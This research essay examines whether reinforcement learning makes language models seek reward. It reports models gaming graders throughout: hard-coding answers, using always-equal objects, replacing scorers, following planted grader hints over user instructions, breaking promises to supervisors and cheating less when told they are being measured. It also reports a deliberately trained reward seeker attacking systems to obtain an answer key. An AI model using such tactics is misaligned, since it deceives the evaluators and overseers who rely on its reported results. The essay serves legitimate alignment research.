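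A model that rarely cheats may still be able to find the unintended routes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short and explicitly tentative investigation, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 could still cheat but did so less when told that its behavior was being measured, so a model that can recognize a test without being told may cheat less during the test than it would elsewhere.

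How the models compare also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's results, but on another benchmark, which peralice helped to build, Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent. Fable also exploited a poorly designed grader in an ordinary programming task. It may have learned to avoid shortcuts that look like traps more thoroughly than it learned to avoid shortcuts in general.

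### Whether the tricks were already in human writing

The main objection to treating these agents as evidence of a search is that they had little to discover. Programmers have long written about faking a test result, hard-coding an expected answer or making an object compare as equal to everything. An agent that tries one of these tricks after a genuine attempt fails may just be using a familiar one, which is consistent with the local reading.

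*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides good evidence that agents readily turn to such tricks. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. When agents had seen a single cheat by a teammate accepted, 94 percent cheated, without any change to their parameters.

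Vaid also ran a rough version of the test of making an outcome worthless, by changing only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but most also copied one labeled as rejected. The outcome therefore had some effect, but for most of the agents it mattered less than seeing the cheat.

METR describes a similar sign of habit. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR suspects that o3 learned this by cheating during training. o3 was acting on a false assumption about its environment, much as an animal may follow a cue that used to accompany food, although its behavior could also be seen as sensible exploration.

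These agents could not have learned from human writing where the loopholes were in environments they had never seen. A general description of how to fake a grade would not include which function METR's scorer called or why o3's first replacement for it failed. o3 had to read unfamiliar code, find the weak point and fit the trick to it. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, agents weighed cheating against using a hint that carried a penalty specified only in that prompt. A boat that carries out a fixed list of commands could not adapt in either of these ways.

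This reply is a good answer to the narrowest version of the local reading, in which training only strengthens particular sequences of actions. It is weaker as evidence about reward. A model fits known techniques to unfamiliar code whenever it helps with somebody's program, and it learned much of that skill from human writing too. The exact program that o3 wrote was surely very improbable under its initial policy, but the chance of writing some program that replaces the grader could have been many times higher.

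Human writing explains how a model knows these tricks, but it is a weaker explanation for how often the model uses them. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models do. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw those either. A model that behaved like a typical person on these tasks should seldom cheat, so something must have made cheating more common in models. The comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make reinforcement learning a likely cause.

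In the same comparisons, the earlier model already cheated 37 percent as often as the later one where the increase was 170 percent, and 76 percent as often where it was 32 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified a behavior that was already common in these settings, as the local reading predicts. But the researchers deliberately included exploits that take little skill, so that weaker models could attempt them. METR gives no rate from before reinforcement learning for o3's more elaborate exploits, so we can't tell whether training made o3 use those routes more often or made it able to use them at all.

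## Whether varied training produces a general search, and for which outcome

A policy trained in a single unchanging environment can score well with one trick. Across many environments with different loopholes, it could learn a separate trick for each, but a policy that works out how an environment assigns its score could use the same method in all of them. Variety is therefore the best reason to expect outcome reward to produce systems that search for routes themselves, since the surprising exploits alone could not show this. We still would not know which outcome such a system searches for, because the reward, the task and many habits usually occur together in training.

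### Separate tricks or one general method

Imagine a set of programming environments that each accept wrong programs for a different reason. One leaves the expected answers in a log file, another passes any program that exits early, and a third skips tests with a certain word in their names. Suppose a policy needs 1,000 runs in an environment to learn the trick that works there, which then earns a reward of 1 every time.

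The alternative is to read the checking code, find what it fails to check, and write a program that exploits the gap. The policy needs 4,000 runs to learn this general method, but those runs can come from any mixture of environments. The method sometimes fails, so its average reward is 0.9. The developer can do 6,000 runs in total and then tests the policy in a held-out environment with its own loophole.

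| Training environments | Runs in each | Total runs needed for all the tricks | Total runs needed for the general method | What the policy ends up with | Reward in the held-out environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | One trick | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Three tricks | 0 |
| 10 | 600 | 10,000 | 4,000 | The general method | 0.9 |

With one or three environments, the policy learns the tricks first. They get slightly more reward than the general method, so switching to that method would not increase its reward. With ten, the policy gets too few runs in any one environment to learn that environment's trick, but all 6,000 runs help it learn the general method. Training rewards the same thing in every row, and only the held-out environment clearly shows whether the policy learned the tricks or the general method.

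I chose these numbers to make variety matter, and it might not matter in a real training run. For it to matter, practice at reading one checker has to help with the next, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network. The policy also has to try the general method often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. A language model trained on a lot of text about software testing is much more likely to do that than a network that begins with random actions.

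Honest programming is also a general method, because a policy that solves the problems correctly earns full reward in all ten environments and in the held-out one without reading any checking code. Varied training therefore favors methods that transfer, which include both honest programming and exploiting the scorer. Exploiting the scorer has an advantage mainly where the problems are too hard for the policy to solve or the scorer gives more reward for something other than a correct solution.

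### How a trait spreads during training

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to work out why a trait becomes more common in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The population is the set of runs that a policy might produce, and a trait is anything that researchers can score in a run. For example, z could be 1 if the model's reasoning mentions the grader (the program or model that scores its work) and 0 if it doesn't. If an update multiplies the probability of each run by a factor w, then

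change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz].

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when probability shifts from runs without the trait to runs with it. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same run. These can happen when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, because an update can change how the network processes the same text.

Suppose 10 percent of runs contain reasoning about the grader, and 60 percent of these succeed, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Overall, 51 percent of runs succeed. If an update keeps each group of runs in proportion to its success rate, the share with such reasoning rises to 0.06/0.51, or about 11.8 percent. This can happen even if the reasoning didn't cause the success and only tends to occur in runs that succeed for another reason. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene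 spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the selection term on its own by training a model on school mathematics problems and tracking three features of its internal activity. Training updated only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so the features of a given text could not change. Whether a feature initially went with high or low reward was associated with the direction in which it later moved, but not reliably with how far. The features also leveled off early, while the model kept improving at mathematics. A correlation with reward at the start of training is therefore only a rough guide to how common a trait will become.

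Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. They report verifying it across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

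The fixed amount of computation matters for the same reason as the budget of 6,000 runs. Spreading the runs over more environments leaves less practice for each local trick, but a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from every run. In real training, the general strategy gains this advantage only if some runs already use it, it earns more on average than the alternatives, and practice carries over between environments. These conditions may not hold even if the training pressures are measured correctly.

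The forum post *Physics of RL* presents one version of the argument in an earlier toy model. It separates runs where the policy reasons about how to get reward from runs where it doesn't, and gives the policy a separate skill level for each. Reasoning about reward becomes more common when the runs containing it earn more. Each skill improves with practice, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. In terms of the two-route model, the reward difference Δ shrinks to zero as training goes on, so the result depends on which kind of run gets ahead before then.

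In a single environment, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts with an advantage and the ordinary skill improves slowly, or if it starts even and its own skill improves fast enough. With more environments, practice in one can speed up learning in the others. The initial policy still matters in this model, as the local reading says, but adding enough environments can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it is rarer at the start. The number of environments required rises roughly linearly with initial rarity when both are on logarithmic scales.

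The result holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The model also assumes that improving ordinary skill does nothing for runs that include reasoning about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic. In the comments, one reader objects that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every environment, the policy may do better by improving that skill than by doing extra reasoning. The reader adds that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

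*Physics of RL* suggests training models on single environments and then on larger sets, to see whether reasoning about reward needs less of a head start when there are more environments. This would test the effect of variety directly, whereas the experiments described below, on OpenAI's o3 and on programming exploits, follow models over the course of training.

### The coin and the end of the level

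A policy can be very good at finding routes and still pursue the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

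In training, the agent might have learned to run right, to pursue the coin, which was the task, or to pursue the reward that came with the coin. All three produce the same behavior when the coin is at the end of the level, so the researchers had to move it to distinguish running right from the other two. Moving the coin is not enough to distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the reward.

| What the policy pursues | Coin moved | Coin no longer earns reward, and the policy knows it |
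|---|---|---|
| Running right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The reward | Goes to the coin | Stops, or looks for something else that earns reward |

CoinRun generates new levels automatically, so the agent practiced getting past many different obstacles. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so training didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end. The number of environments therefore matters less than whether they distinguish between the possible aims. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study this kind of generalization on a much larger scale, with more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and identify salient features as a driving factor.

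More varied training can distinguish a policy that pursues the task from one that follows a habit, but it may not distinguish pursuing the task from pursuing the reward. Both earn the same score when the scorer is accurate, and pursuing the reward earns more when the scorer is wrong. Adding environments with inaccurate scorers would therefore push the policy toward pursuing the reward, and adding environments with accurate scorers would not push it back. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that expanding the training distribution may not remove reward-seeking.

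"Reward" can also mean several things. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. One version takes over its own reward signal and sets it to infinity, while another forces the user to exercise endlessly. Both get a high score, but the first pursues the score itself and the second pursues the quantities used to calculate it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several similar aims plausible. Reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is simple and needs no unnecessary intermediate reasoning, but other aims share those properties.

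### Turner's argument and the replies to it

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt that training on reward produces a policy that wants reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, cites an example from the essay in which a robot has learned a pattern, roughly that if the trash detector is active near the center of view, it grabs the trash with a particular motor routine. Reward strengthened this pattern because it was active when the robot did something that scored well, but the pattern refers only to trash and an arm. A policy made up of many such patterns could earn almost all the available reward without representing reward.

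If Turner is right, an exploit doesn't show that the agent was pursuing a goal. The boat in CoastRunners may have circled because circling had earned points before, just as the robot grabs trash because grabbing trash had been rewarded. *Physics of RL* accepts that, even after unlimited training, a policy could in principle be a lookup table of good actions.

The argument allows for an exception. If a policy thinks about the grader in some of its successful runs, reward can strengthen those thoughts along with everything else that led to the success. The trash robot presumably had no such thoughts, but a language model can have them from the beginning because it has read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. Varied training may then spread them, because thinking about the grader can help in many environments.

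So if a model learned to pursue the grader's approval, that would be consistent with Turner's account of how reward works. It would show that the patterns reward strengthens can include patterns about reward. Recent experiments have begun to measure whether this happens in practice, which depends on the model and its training.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, such as wondering what a hidden test might check. This reasoning became more common during the training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of runs where the model wrote that its alignment was being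 evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

In one test, metagaming kept rising while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

During this period, the model paid more attention to graders, but observed successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments. Thinking about hidden tests may have helped the model do honest work, since a programmer who wonders what the tests will cover is more likely to handle unusual inputs. These results show that the model had knowledge of graders, or at least a growing interest in them, but they don't show that it searched for exploits.

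A toy environment tested more directly whether the model would follow a grader or its instructions. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for a random odd number, but what looks like a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In repeated tests, a late checkpoint followed such hints more often than an early one or the finished o3 did. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that using the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. It also decoded hints written in a deliberately obscure programming language.

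This behavior shows a preference for the apparent score over the instruction, but very little search, because the model only has to follow the hint. Decoding the difficult hints took some persistence. The setup is also odd enough that a model might mistake the block of data for the real instruction. Warning the model against the hint makes this less likely, but doesn't always rule it out.

### Changing what the model believes about the grader

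A better test is to change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behavior follows. Højmark and colleagues did this in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained the model to predict synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that treated a new claim about the grader's preference as true. Stating the preference in the prompt would be unreliable, because the model might not believe it or might recognize a test. The documents described what various parties wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

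A model's response to a single new belief turned out to be hard to interpret. A model that believes the grader rewards a certain programming style might adopt it to get the reward, or because it infers that users must like the style too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

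Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite pairs of beliefs. In the first pair, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second pair reversed this. The difference in how often the two copies used comprehensions measured how much the model favored what the grader rewarded over what users preferred. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to satisfy users, one to satisfy the grader and one to satisfy OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to satisfy.

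They then applied it to checkpoints from the o3 training run, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents instead described conflicts between users, leadership and European law, so the training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

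In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
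|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers used a version of the test that moves an outcome to see whether a policy follows it, but they changed only the model's belief about the reward. The late checkpoint's behavior followed that belief closely. A habit of finishing tasks, or a settled commitment to honesty, would not have produced such a large gap.

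This is the clearest evidence here that a model can choose actions by their expected reward, and the main objection to taking Turner's argument as reassurance. It shows knowledge of the grader and a preference for pleasing it, but not a search for a route, because the model only had to choose between keeping its promise and using a tool it already had.

The percentages are less informative about normal behavior. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The measurements also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. The early and late checkpoints also differ in how much training they had, so comparing them doesn't show what the variety of training contributed.

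Training on reward hacks can strengthen the same preference. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's favored style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to hack moved much less. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model can hack without seeking reward. For example, it may have a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without thinking about the grader. A reward-seeker may also behave well when it expects a reward for doing so.

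The effect of reinforcement learning may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in their training tasks and in many other ways, so we can't tell which difference explains the failure. But it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces a reward-seeker.

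### Learning about a checker before hacking it persistently

A model could form beliefs about its grader before exploiting it, or it could stumble on a trick first and understand it later. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked both beliefs and exploitation during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 programming problems with a flawed pytest checker that was open to the same three tricks Hu and colleagues had used. This checker supplied the observed reward, and a complete set of hidden tests supplied the hidden reward. The prompts mentioned neither the tricks nor the hidden tests.

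At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of programs, including some hacks. They asked whether each program solved its problem, whether the checker would accept it, and how a wrong program could get past the checker. Other language models scored the answers. The model's abilities crossed the researchers' threshold in this order:

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
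| Judging whether a program is correct | About 27 |
| Predicting whether the checker will accept it | About 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the checker | About 103 |
| Persistent hacking, in at least 25% of runs | About 164 |

Knowledge of the checker also helped predict later hacking. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5 percent of runs, those with a high score hacked in 37 percent of runs 20 steps later. Low-scoring checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of runs reached only 25 percent.

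Still, this order doesn't show that the model understood the checker before it first found an exploit. In an example from step 40, the model returned an object that counted as equal to anything, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the same trick as a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. In this case, the trick came before the understanding, as Turner's account would suggest. The questions also showed the model finished hacks, which are easier to explain than to invent.

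To see what would happen if some tricks stopped working, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at around step 180, when it hacked in about 40 percent of runs. In three of the copies, they blocked two of the tricks and continued training. Each copy shifted toward the remaining trick, which after 60 steps appeared in 49 to 61 percent of runs and accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all hacks. The model began using the remaining trick more 12 to 17 steps after it got better at explaining it.

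The modest search reading predicts this result, since training led to another way of getting a high score after the researchers closed two others. But this would have required little search if the model already used all three tricks occasionally, because training would only have had to strengthen the one that still worked. The copies also kept learning throughout, so their change of route doesn't show that a finished policy would look for another trick when one failed.

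Another copy trained with the complete tests instead of the flawed ones. Its hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its knowledge score hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, persistent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Retained knowledge could explain the fast return, but so could the remaining hacks, because training can reinforce a trick that still appears in 3 percent of runs without the model having to find it again.

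Direct changes to the network give better evidence that knowledge of the checker contributed to the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming problems without the checker fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But ordinary failures also became more common when the checker was present, so the change did not affect only hacking.

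In the experiment, a model learned how a grader worked and used that knowledge to exploit a flaw. The experiment used many programming problems but only one flawed grader, with three known loopholes. A model evidently doesn't need a variety of graders to learn how one of them works. Variety might still affect whether it applies that knowledge to a grader it has never seen.

### A reward seeker in new environments

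Anthropic's reward seeker, which was deliberately trained in 80 environments with known loopholes, comes closer to such a test. It later attacked systems in simulated security tests to obtain an answer key. An answer key is useful mainly for getting a good score, so the attacks suggest a preference for the score over doing the task as intended. The model also had to find a way into particular systems, which is much more like searching for a route than choosing between two programming styles.

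How much more the result shows depends on what the 80 environments had taught the model. If they had already rewarded similar attacks, the model may have been adapting a method it knew to a new target. If they had rewarded only simpler cheats, such as faking test results, training must have strengthened something more general. To find out whether variety was responsible, researchers could train a second copy of the starting model for just as long in only one or two of the environments, then give it the same security tests.
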